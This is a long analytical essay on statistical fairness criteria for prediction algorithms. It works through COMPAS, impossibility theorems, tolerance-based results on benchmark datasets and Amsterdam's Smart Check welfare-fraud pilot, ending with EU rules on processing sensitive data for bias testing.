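| | Room A | Room B |
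|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads, landed heads | 9 | 6 |
| Predicted heads, landed tails | 1 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, landed heads | 1 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, landed tails | 9 | 6 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 60% |

The program has unequal error rates, so if it is fair, fairness does not require equal error rates. The example counts equally against predictive parity, the criterion Northpointe chose. It does not count against calibration, because in either room 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 should get heads. On Hedden's view, Flores and colleagues therefore made the most important finding in the COMPAS dispute, although meeting a necessary condition for fairness does not prove that COMPAS is fair.

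The most obvious objection is to applying Hedden's coin example to courts. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a summary of one reply, which accepts that these criteria are not necessary for every automated system but argues that Hedden's case does not apply to most systems in use today. The criteria might still be necessary for some of the most common ones. Unlike the coins, defendants are not labelled with their probabilities, so a program has to estimate their risk from whatever data somebody decided to collect. Those data may be more informative about one group than about another.

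An extreme case shows how little calibration alone rules out. Suppose COMPAS scored white defendants individually but gave every Black defendant in Broward County the same score, 0.51. That score would be calibrated, since 51% of them reoffend. A court that detained everyone with a score above 0.5 would then detain all the Black defendants, including every one who would not have reoffended. An auditor would see this immediately in the false positive rate. Hedden could answer that the unfairness lies in ignoring what the court knows about each Black defendant, and that the error rate is only a symptom. That seems right, but an auditor who can see only scores and outcomes has to rely on symptoms such as error rates.

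The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defended a similar view before Hedden, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that equal predictive accuracy concerns what a court should believe about a defendant, while fairness usually concerns what the court does. She prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives, and treats a difference between groups as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself. In the Broward data, the ratio is about 1.5 for Black defendants (805 wrongly flagged, 532 missed reoffenders) and about 0.76 for white defendants (349 and 461). Where high risk leads to detention, errors about Black defendants are therefore more often wrongful detentions, while errors about white defendants are more often mistaken releases.

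Other philosophers doubt that calibration deserves special status. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, points out that people do not think a lack of calibration is unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and finds it difficult to see why algorithms should be different. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, compare the moral arguments for calibration and for equal error rates, and conclude that violating calibration is unfair in some cases but not in others. If they are right, no fixed list of statistical constraints will suit every system, so somebody has to justify the choice of constraints for each use.

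In *Reconciling Algorithmic Fairness Criteria* (2023), Fabian Beigang tries to keep both sides' criteria by comparing error rates and predictive values only after matching members of the two groups on features relevant to the prediction. Base rates need not differ in a matched population, and the impossibility proofs depend on that difference. For a solver, this would mean changing the facts about the population and keeping the fairness constraints. The difficulty is then choosing the features. Matching defendants on their number of previous arrests, a seemingly natural choice for a risk score, would treat people who have behaved differently as alike if the police have arrested one group more readily.

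## Benchmark datasets: how much conflict remains when small gaps are allowed

Suppose 50% of the shelter's group A and 49% of group B are still homeless after six months. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies just as it would if the rates were 50% and 10%, so no imperfect score can meet all three of its conditions. But a program could give everyone in group A a score of 0.50 and everyone in group B 0.49. The scores would be calibrated in both groups, and the average scores of people with the same outcome would differ between the groups by only 0.01, which hardly anyone would complain about. The theorem excludes only a gap of exactly zero, so a designer can't use it to learn whether the smallest possible gap is 0.01 or 0.40.

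How much conflict remains when small gaps are allowed depends on the data. Researchers mostly study this question on benchmark datasets, public collections of records that many of them reuse to compare results. The COMPAS records have become one. Another is Adult, an extract from the US census used to predict who earns more than $50,000.

### A fixed total of unfairness

Elzayn and Goldin derived an identity for scores that are globally calibrated, meaning calibrated for both groups taken together. Such a score can still be too low for one group and too high for the other. They measure two kinds of gap between groups A and B:

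- miscalibration, at each score: the share of A with the outcome minus the share of B with the outcome, among people who have that score;
- error imbalance, at each outcome: A's average score minus B's, among people who have that outcome.

Each gap has a weight, which is the share of the population at that score or outcome multiplied by *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is group A's share of those people. A gap therefore counts for little where there are few people, or where nearly all of them belong to one group. The identity is

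weighted error imbalance + weighted miscalibration = mean squared error × *D*.

The mean squared error is the average of (outcome − score)², where the outcome is 1 or 0. *D* is group A's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

The proof uses covariance, the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. Let *Y* be 1 for people with the outcome and 0 for the rest, let *G* be 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of B, and let *Z* be the score.

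1. Among people with the same score, the miscalibration gap times *a*(1 − *a*) is the covariance of *Y* and *G*. The weighted miscalibration, *C*, is therefore the average covariance of *Y* and *G* within scores. In the same way, the weighted imbalance, *B*, is the average covariance of *Z* and *G* within outcomes.
2. Any covariance equals the average covariance within classes plus the covariance of the class averages. If the classes are the scores, global calibration makes the average outcome in each class equal to the score. So cov(*Y*, *G*) = *C* + cov(*Z*, *G*).
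3. If the classes are the two outcomes, the covariance of the class averages is *vSD*. Here *v* is the variance of *Y*, and *S* is how much higher the average score is among people with the outcome than among the rest. So cov(*Z*, *G*) = *B* + *vSD*.
4. For the same reason, cov(*Y*, *G*) = *vD*. Combining the three equations gives *B* + *C* = *v*(1 − *S*)*D*.
5. Since *vS* is the covariance of *Y* and *Z*, *v*(1 − *S*) is var(*Y*) − cov(*Y*, *Z*). Global calibration makes cov(*Y*, *Z*) equal to var(*Z*), and it makes the mean squared error equal to var(*Y*) − var(*Z*). So *v*(1 − *S*) is the mean squared error.

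In an example with two groups of equal size and base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, everyone receives their group's base rate as a score. In group A, every squared error is 0.25. In group B, the average is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, so the overall mean squared error is 0.23. Group A makes up 62.5% of the people with the outcome and 41.67% of those without it, which gives *D* = 0.2083. The right-hand side is 0.23 × 0.2083 = 0.0479.

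On the left-hand side there is no miscalibration, because each score belongs to a single group and is right for it. All of the total is error imbalance:

| | With the outcome | Without the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in average score | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share of the population | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| *a*(1 − *a*) | 0.2344 | 0.2431 |
| Gap × weight | 0.0188 | 0.0292 |

The two contributions add up to 0.0479, as they should. Suppose the designer removes the imbalance by giving everyone a score of 0.4, the base rate of the whole population. The average scores are then equal for both outcomes, but 0.4 is too low for group A and too high for group B. The miscalibration is 0.2 with a weight of 0.25, so the total is 0.05. The change replaces imbalance with miscalibration and slightly increases the total, because the new score is less accurate.

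Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem follows directly. If every gap is zero, then either the mean squared error is zero (perfect prediction) or *D* is zero (equal base rates).

### Gaps that cancel, and outcomes that are not yes or no

The gaps in the identity have signs, so a gap against one group can offset a gap against the other. In the version of Hedden's coin example with two rooms of twenty people, the base rates are equal, so the total is zero. But people whose coins land heads have an average score of 0.82 in room A and 0.52 in room B, while those whose coins land tails average 0.18 in room A and 0.48 in room B. The gaps of +0.30 and −0.30 have equal weights, so they cancel.

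This weakens one of Elzayn and Goldin's conclusions, that accuracy and fairness are complements because a more accurate score has a smaller total. Giving everyone in both rooms a score of 0.5 would be less accurate than reading the coins, but it would leave no gaps. They acknowledge that the offsetting is arithmetic, not an ethical judgement, and that a regulator could limit the largest gap instead.

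The identity in this form also requires a yes-or-no outcome. With more possible outcomes, an imperfect score can pass both tests even when the groups differ. In Elzayn and Goldin's counterexample, the outcome is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the program's only input is whether that number is above one half. The program predicts 0.75 if it is and 0.25 if it isn't. Group A makes up 90% of the people in the upper half and 10% of those in the lower half, but within each half group membership has nothing to do with the outcome. Each prediction is therefore right on average for both groups, and any two people with the same outcome get the same prediction, even though the average outcome is 0.70 in group A and 0.30 in group B.

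If the records showed only whether the outcome was above one half, the same information would predict it perfectly, and the example would fall under the familiar exception for perfect prediction. Elzayn and Goldin also prove that the impossibility returns if Group A's share never changes direction as the outcome rises and the average prediction never changes faster than the outcome. The counterexample breaks the second condition because the prediction jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at the midpoint.

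### Where the total goes in real data

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS, Adult, German Credit (loan applicants, grouped by age) and Bank Marketing (a Portuguese bank's customers, also grouped by age). They trained four types of model on each dataset, starting with one feature and adding more until they had used them all, and recalibrated every model. As the models became more accurate, the total of the gaps fell, closely matching the right-hand side of the identity. But the identity is arithmetic and holds for any globally calibrated score, so this mainly confirms that the gaps can be estimated well from samples of this size.

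In their second experiment, whose result was not guaranteed in advance, they applied nine ready-made fairness methods from two open-source toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, along with a logistic regression that penalised error imbalance. Methods that reduced one kind of gap tended to increase the other. They also tended to lose accuracy, which raised the total. On COMPAS, penalising the imbalance among reoffenders reversed the sign of the imbalance among non-reoffenders.

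The identity also works for a program that only flags people, if each person's score is the share of reoffenders among everyone flagged or among everyone not flagged, whichever group they are in. ProPublica's counts for Broward County can be used to calculate how COMPAS's total splits between the two sides' complaints. The mean squared error is 0.226 and *D* is 0.116, so the total is 0.0263.

| Gap (Black minus white defendants) | Size | Contribution to the total |
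|---|---|---|
| Reoffending among flagged people | 3.8 points | 0.0038 |
| Reoffending among unflagged people | 6.1 points | 0.0078 |
| Flags among reoffenders | 19.7 points | 0.0062 |
| Flags among non-reoffenders | 21.4 points | 0.0085 |

The gaps in error rates that ProPublica criticized account for 56% of the total, while the gap in positive predictive value, the measure Northpointe defended, accounts for only 15%. The remaining 30% or so comes from the people COMPAS did not flag, whom neither side discussed much.

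At COMPAS's level of accuracy, no choice of flags could have kept all four gaps within five points. With these two groups, the weights for each kind of gap add up to at most 0.24, so gaps of five points could account for no more than 2 × 0.24 × 0.05 = 0.024, which is less than 0.0263. Keeping all four gaps that small would require a program with a lower mean squared error.

### Counting the programs that pass

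The conflict becomes much milder if a designer drops one of those four requirements. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, asked how often the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the positive predictive value can all be nearly equal. In the previous section, making two of these equal for Broward County left a gap of 17 points in false positive rates. Sharing the difference among all three makes each gap small:

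| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 65% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 55% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 21% |
| Reoffending among unflagged people | 43% | 29% |

These figures satisfy Chouldechova's identity with base rates of 51% and 39%, and the two groups differ by no more than five points in each of the first three rows. The program would miss about half of the reoffenders, so it isn't very good. The last row has a gap of 14 points, so much of the conflict has moved to a measure that is not among Bell and colleagues' criteria.

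Bell and colleagues counted such solutions with a constraint solver. They divided each rate into steps of one percentage point, and the solver listed every combination that satisfied the identity in both groups and stayed within the tolerance. They also capped the predictive value and the false negative rate at 99% to exclude the degenerate exceptions to the theorem. With no tolerance, the solver found 3,640 combinations across all pairs of base rates, all of them where the two base rates were equal. With a tolerance of ten points, it found 199,314. With a tolerance of five points, it still found many when the base rates differed by as much as 20 points. The absolute counts depend on the size of the steps, so they are useful mainly for comparing tolerances.

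Base rates of 40% and 50% allowed more solutions than 10% and 20%, although the gap is ten points in both cases. Chouldechova's identity explains this because it depends on *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 1.5 times as large at 50% as at 40%, but 2.25 times as large at 20% as at 10%. The three rates therefore have to differ more between the groups when the outcome is rare.

Bell and colleagues then looked for fair selections in five real datasets: Ukrainian school-leaving tests, Portuguese pupils, Taiwanese borrowers, Bangladeshi diabetes patients and the American Community Survey. They combined each outcome with attributes such as sex, race or education, which gave 32 pairs. For each pair, they used an optimiser to look for a way to select a fixed share of the people, 30% of them wrongly, so that each group's three rates were between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. The optimiser found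 one for every size of selection in 15 pairs, for some sizes in another 14, and for no size in the remaining three. One of these three was the German test, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones. When the groups combined race and sex, the base rates for income spread further apart, and the largest workable selection shrank from 50% of the people to 35%.

The optimiser selected people using their true outcomes, which no real program has when it makes decisions. A success therefore proves that a fair list of people exists, but not that a model could find it from the available features. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find such a model. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) works on that problem, using integer programming to adjust a trained model's decisions so that they come as close as possible to equality on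 three incompatible criteria.

The conflict between independence and separation can be smaller still. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that, for any flag, the gap in flagging rates plus the largest gap in error rates is at least the difference in base rates times the difference between the hit rate and the false positive rate. In their version of the COMPAS data, the base rates differ by 13 points. The best rule with equal error rates had a hit rate 31 points above its false positive rate, so the flagging rates had to differ by only about four points. On held-out defendants, the gaps totaled 1.87 times the minimum, but with so few records that could be chance.

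### Small in points, large as a ratio

Bell and colleagues measured gaps in percentage points when they counted solutions but switched to ratios for the real data. They explained that false positive rates of 0.2% and 4% are within five percentage points of each other, even though one is twenty times the other.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) describes a lending model that predicted default for fewer than 4% of borrowers in every income group. Its largest gap between groups was therefore only 2.4 percentage points, which made it look nearly fair, but it flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest. A correction brought that ratio to 0.97, but only because the model then predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, twice the actual rate.

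Narla tested ThresholdOptimizer, a Fairlearn tool that sets a separate cutoff for each group after training, in eight evaluations ranging from bar exams to farm loans. Two of them used the same law school data. The method assumes that the organisation knows each person's group and may use it in decisions. When the aim was equal selection rates, the tool narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap started above 20 points and widened it in 3 of the 4 where it started below 5. Narla concludes that organisations should measure the initial gap before correcting anything.

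The evidence for the harmful half of this pattern is weak. One of the three gaps that widened grew only from 1.8 to 1.9 points, and a gap that starts near zero can hardly shrink. The failures at the other end were mostly measurement errors. The COMPAS test data contained one Native American and seven Asian defendants, and Narla's measure compares the most and least favoured groups regardless of their size. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 people raised the number of successes from 9 to 13 out of 14. The last failure disappeared when Narla chose the cutoffs using records the model had not been trained on.

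Narla imposed equal selection rates and equal error rates in separate runs, so these results don't measure how far the two criteria conflict. They do show that a tolerance of a few percentage points is meaningless for a group of seven people.

### What "No-Free-Fairness" assumes

Than (2026) argues in *No-Free-Fairness* that unfairness is unavoidable even with a single criterion. Than measures disparity as the average loss for everyone outside a group divided by the average loss for those inside it, so parity is 1. The loss can be any nonnegative quantity, such as the error rate.

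The first theorem assumes that even the best possible rule makes some errors in the group. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population and no program can get its error rate below 20%, while 5% is achievable for everyone else. The lowest overall error rate is then 6.5%. Equal error rates would require a rate of at least 20% for everyone, and a ratio of 0.8 between the two rates would still require 16.4% overall. This is a real conflict between equality and accuracy, but it arises because one group is harder to predict. If 20% were the best achievable rate for both groups, the most accurate program would also have equal error rates. Than's description of any decision rule as "either bad or unfair" is therefore too strong. The theorem also does not apply to the false positive rate alone, since a program that flags nobody has no false positives.

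Another theorem applies the same arithmetic to the best rule in a limited class of models instead of the best possible rule. If a bank uses only straight-line formulas and the repayment pattern in one group is curved, the bank will face this trade-off even with unlimited data.

Than's remaining theorem says that when a perfect rule exists but must be learned from a finite sample, every learning method has some population in which the expected ratio is at least 1/4. The ratio's denominator has a floor *c* to avoid division by a number close to zero. The proof divides the people outside the group into at least twice as many cells as there are records and gives each cell a random label. At least half of the cells therefore contain no records, and the method errs on about half of the people in them. But a lower bound of 1/4 does not establish inequality, because a program with perfect parity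 has a ratio of 1, which also satisfies the bound.

Than also infers that strict fairness can require exponentially many records. This does not follow from the stated bound, a worst-case error of at least *c*(1 − *p*)/4, where *p* is the group's share of the population. The bound holds for every *c* up to 1, and the error doesn't depend on *c*. Taking *c* = 1 shows that every learning method has an error of at least (1 − *p*)/4 on some population, with or without a fairness requirement, which is the classical "no free lunch" result. A theorem showing that fairness slows learning would have to compare methods that must meet a fairness requirement with methods that need not.

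### The Pokémon theorem

The results so far concern a fixed list of criteria. In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie identify the largest sets of common definitions that a yes-or-no classifier can satisfy together, the positive counterpart of an unsatisfiable core. Satisfying every definition in such a set would still not prove a classifier fair, according to a result on finite lists of criteria that Matsui Smola and Smola call the "Pokémon theorem."

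In the theorem, a criterion assigns a number to each person's data and requires the two groups to have the same average. Suppose the shelter's checklist requires equal shares of guests under 30 and equal shares of first-time guests.

| | Under 30, first stay | Under 30, returning | Older, first stay | Older, returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Group B | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |

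In both groups, half the guests are under 30 and half are staying for the first time, so both criteria hold. But young first-timers and older returners together make up 60% of group A and 40% of group B, which violates a criterion that counts these two types. A program that flagged only young first-timers would flag guests in group A 50% more often than guests in group B.

The general proof has the same structure. A kernel, a measure of similarity between people, turns each group's data into a vector. A suitable kernel gives different vectors to different distributions. Let δ be the difference between the two groups' vectors. Each criterion is also a vector, and its violation is its inner product with δ. If every criterion on the list is satisfied, δ is perpendicular to all of them. The criterion that points along δ is therefore not on the list, and its violation is the length of δ, which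 is positive because the groups differ.

With only four types of guest, three well-chosen criteria would be enough to prove that the groups are identical, because the shares must add up to 100%. Matsui Smola and Smola show that no finite list of criteria can prove this when the data can take infinitely many values. Allowing tolerances does not help either. If *m* independent criteria, each of length one, all hold to within ε, some other criterion is still violated whenever δ is longer than √*m* × ε.

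Longer lists of criteria leave less undetected. Using the criteria along which people's data vary most, Matsui Smola and Smola needed 12 to account for 90% of the squared difference between men and women in Adult, 2 for Black and white defendants in COMPAS, and 30 for white and non-white respondents in Californian census data. A single criterion built from the difference between the groups did about as well as the noise in the data allowed.

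### Is every difference unfair?

The theorem proves that some average differs between the groups. Matsui Smola and Smola call such a difference a violated fairness criterion, and their argument that no checklist can certify fairness relies on that label. In an appendix, they concede that whether a difference matters for a particular decision depends on the application.

The name is hard to defend for every difference. The criterion the theorem produces compares the groups' data and need not involve the program's decisions. A shelter that admitted everyone and flagged nobody would still violate it if its two groups of guests differed in any way. In the COMPAS data, the violated criterion is most closely related to age. The age difference between Black and white defendants in Broward County may be worth knowing, but like the difference between Hedden's two rooms of coins, it doesn't show that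 a program has wronged anybody.

A difference seems to count as unfair only if it also affects people through the program's decisions and there is a reason why the groups should be equal in that respect. The difference for young first-timers could meet both conditions if a flag meant a visit from an inspector and youth had no bearing on the need for one. If the flag instead brought an offer of help that young first-timers needed more than others, the city would want the same difference.

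The theorem is still a good reason to distrust a passed checklist, because a harmful difference can exist in a combination that nobody thought to test. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues more broadly that because formal definitions of fairness are incompatible, policymakers who want algorithms to promote justice need a different method, which he calls substantive algorithmic fairness. A solver can establish which gaps are compatible and how small they can be, but not which of them are unjust.

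## Amsterdam's welfare check: fairness targets and limits on sensitive data

When Amsterdam built Smart Check, a program for selecting welfare applications to investigate, the city had to decide which gaps between groups were unjust, because no theorem could settle that question. Work began in 2019 and ended after a live trial in 2023. The city gave journalists its code and ran their tests on its confidential records, so outsiders can follow the project from the choice of a fairness criterion to the trial in which the program failed to meet that criterion. Projects like this also face conflicting legal rules, because a city has to look for ethnic discrimination but the law restricts its use of the ethnic data it would need.

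### What the program predicted

In Amsterdam, a caseworker screens every welfare application and sends the suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city wanted its Smart Check algorithm to take over the first screening and to flag fewer people, more accurately.

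Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The program turned the inputs into a risk score and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes three steps after a flag, in which one employee checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated and a third decided on the benefit.

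The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so any prejudice in their choices could carry over into the model. The records also differed from the applications that Smart Check would assess in use. According to Lighthouse Reports' technical account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than 50% of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

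### Choosing among four measures

Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model, comparing applicants with and without Dutch citizenship.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged applicants, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate: wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share: wrong flags as a share of the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
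| False positive rate: wrong flags as a share of people who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The first row measures independence, which Lighthouse calls statistical parity. The false discovery rate is one minus the positive predictive value, so equal false discovery rates are the standard Northpointe defended in the COMPAS dispute. The model's false discovery rate was worse for Dutch applicants, while the other three measures were worse for non-Dutch applicants.

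Amsterdam chose the false positive share. The city reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and that each group should bear this harm in proportion to its size. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure gave too much weight to the efficiency of the predictions and too little to the burden on vulnerable groups.

The choice had a consequence that depends on the base rates. A group's false positive share is

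(1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

Dividing the third row by the fourth gives the share of applicants who did not need investigating, which was 53% of the Dutch group and 40% of the non-Dutch group. The base rates were therefore about 47% and 60%. If the program wrongly flagged 14% of each group, the false positive rates would be 26% for Dutch applicants and 35% for non-Dutch applicants. Among applicants who did not need investigating, those who were not Dutch would still be almost a third more likely to be investigated than those who were. When the base rates differ, the two criteria can both hold only if the program wrongly flags no one.

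This conflict is much weaker when the outcome is rare. If 5% of Dutch and 7% of non-Dutch applications needed investigating, equal false positive shares would leave the false positive rates within about 2% of each other. Base rates of 47% and 60% suggest that the table describes a sample with many suspicious cases rather than the city's normal intake, so it probably exaggerates the conflict the city would have faced in daily use.

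The criteria that Amsterdam passed over do not all conflict with the one it chose. If the program had flagged 40% of each group and 35% of the flags had been wrong in each, the first three measures would have been equal across the groups, even with the base rates above. The gap in false positive rates would have fallen from 18 points to 8. But the gap among unflagged applications would have widened, with 35% of Dutch and 56% of non-Dutch applications needing investigation, compared with 40% and 52% under the original model. This example does not show that such a program could have been built from 15 inputs.

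### Reweighting, and a reversal in the live pilot

In May 2022 the city ran the original model on applications from the previous year. Experts reinvestigated the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, 14% more likely to wrongly flag men, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals.

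The developers then reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants labelled investigation-worthy and non-Western applicants labelled not investigation-worthy, and less weight to the other two combinations. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them investigation-worthy. With a weight of 1.25 for the first two combinations and 0.83 for the others, each group counts as about 50 worthy and 50 unworthy cases. A model's fit to the training data then improves less if it treats an input common among non-Western applicants as a sign that someone is investigation-worthy.

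After reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants in the test data had almost the same false positive share. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city then piloted it on live applications in the spring and summer of 2023.

The gaps returned, mostly in the opposite direction. Smart Check was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch than non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse also found that the number of investigations rose while the chance of finding an investigation-worthy case barely changed. The city gives a more favourable account on its research website, openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and calls the bias analysis inconclusive. The published material does not settle the disagreement. According to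 Lighthouse, the program had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there were no parallel results to compare it with.

"Inconclusive" is a reasonable description of the gap between women and men. The pilot processed nearly 1,600 applications. If half came from women and the program wrongly flagged one man in ten, a 22% difference would mean about 98 women and 80 men were wrongly flagged. Two groups with the same underlying rate would differ by at least that much about one time in six. The same percentage difference would be stronger evidence if there were more wrong flags, so whether the result is inconclusive depends on counts that neither account gives in its text.

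### A missed target is a different problem from a conflict

Lighthouse attributes the project's difficulties partly to the mathematics of fairness criteria. Reweighting narrowed the gap in false positives between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, but the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. Lighthouse describes this as mathematically guaranteed, saying that when base rates differ, reducing one kind of gap will "invariably" increase another.

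That claim is too strong. The impossibility theorems rule out closing every gap, but they allow every gap to be narrowed, and the example with 40% flagged in each group narrows all four gaps in the table at once. Lighthouse measured a side effect of one repair to one model. It also found that full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants, fared even worse after reweighting, which was another side effect of that repair. The arithmetic allows equal treatment by both nationality and parenthood, but the developers had corrected for nationality without looking at parenthood.

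Smart Check met Amsterdam's fairness target, an equal false positive share, on old records but missed it on new ones. The reversal in the pilot did not come from a conflict between criteria, since the city had only one target and many programs satisfy it, including one that flags nobody. A solver given the city's fairness rule would have correctly reported that it could be satisfied, but this would not have prevented the pilot's failure.

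One possible cause of the miss is the cutoff of 0.56, which Lighthouse thinks was too low for a population with far fewer cases worth investigating than the training data. That would explain the extra investigations, but not why the gap changed direction.

A fall in the base rates could have made the program miss its target even if its error rates had stayed the same. With false positive rates of 26% for Dutch applicants and 35% for non-Dutch applicants, the groups have equal false positive shares when 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants do not need investigating. At base rates of 5% and 7%, the shares become 25% and 32%. But this shift would have hurt non-Dutch applicants, whereas the pilot's gap disadvantaged Dutch applicants. Either the error rates must have changed, or chance played a large part.

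### The objections, and why the city stopped

The city's data protection officer, the consulting firm Deloitte and others the city consulted approved the project. But after several meetings, the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city in March 2022 to stop. It called the use of age as a risk factor discriminatory and objected that the city was using personal data without democratic control. Since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, it also thought searching everyone's data was disproportionate. The developers removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

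Only the first of these objections concerned bias. A program could be equal on all four measures and still be a disproportionate way to find a few fraudulent applications, but nobody had written proportionality down as a testable constraint.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality might leave the program unfair to migrant women, and that a fix for migrant women might leave it unfair to people in certain postcodes. This is a practical example of Matsui Smola and Smola's result that no finite checklist can show that two groups are treated alike in every respect. In November 2023, de Zwart recommended ending the project, arguing that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the inevitable risk of automated unequal treatment.

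Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped it that month. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city could not be certain of meeting its condition that the program must not discriminate unintentionally. No amount of testing could have met that condition as worded. A larger pilot would have narrowed the range of gaps compatible with the data, but the city would still have needed to say how small a gap was acceptable. The project team had asked for about 12 more months.

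The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to screening by caseworkers, whose decisions had shown bias against women and Dutch nationals in the city's own test. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the existing process was discriminatory, but added that the council had always said so.

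In a 2024 letter to the city council, the alderman announced a trial of random checks alongside those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias affected enforcement (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*). Random checks would also have helped Smart Check, because they show how many applications in each group need investigating, which cannot be learned from cases selected by caseworkers.

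### Testing for bias without the data

The alderman's letter also describes a safeguard against prejudice. The welfare office does not ask about or record applicants' religion or origin. This keeps caseworkers from seeing that information in the file, but it also prevents auditors from using it to check whether caseworkers or programs treat people differently.

Smart Check's developers avoided this problem by testing for bias by nationality, which is not a special category of data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Nationality is a poor substitute for ethnic origin, because a Dutch citizen whose parents came from Morocco counts as Dutch in every figure above. Yet most victims of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, were migrants or the children of migrants.

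Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about ethnic origin, religion and health, among other things, unless an exception applies (*EU Digital Laws*). This can conflict with the EU's AI Act. Article 10(2) of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them (current wording in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A program that screens welfare applications would probably count as high-risk.

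Let *D* mean that the city processes sensitive data and *T* that it tests the program for ethnic bias. The conflict then takes three formulas:

1. not *D* (the city does not process sensitive data)
2. *T* (it tests for bias)
3. if *T* then *D* (testing requires those data)

The second formula makes *T* true, so the third makes *D* true, but the first makes *D* false. The three form a minimal unsatisfiable core, so dropping any one removes the conflict. If the city drops the first, it collects the data and tests. If it drops the second, it does neither, roughly like a welfare office that records no one's origins and never tests. If it drops the third, it tests by some other means.

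Only the first two formulas are rules. The third is a claim about what testing requires, and it may be false in some cases, such as when anonymised records are good enough. As long as it is true, the conflict is inevitable, like the one over the shelter's guest list.

### The exception as the law stands

European lawmakers resolved the conflict by weakening the first formula. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data for bias detection and correction. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this exception to Article 4a. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, and IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* dates its entry into force to 27 July.

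The new article keeps the old test for high-risk systems. Providers may process the data "exceptionally" and only as far as strictly necessary, in the wording that ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act* reproduces. Six conditions from the old paragraph must all be met:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- there are technical limits on reuse, and privacy protections such as pseudonyms;
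- only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls;
- no other party receives the data or gains access to them;
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- the provider records why it needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

The main change is that the political agreement behind the regulation extends the exception to systems that are not high-risk, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. In January 2026, Europe's data protection authorities had recommended that lawmakers allow such processing only where strictly necessary and within clear limits, the National Law Review reported.

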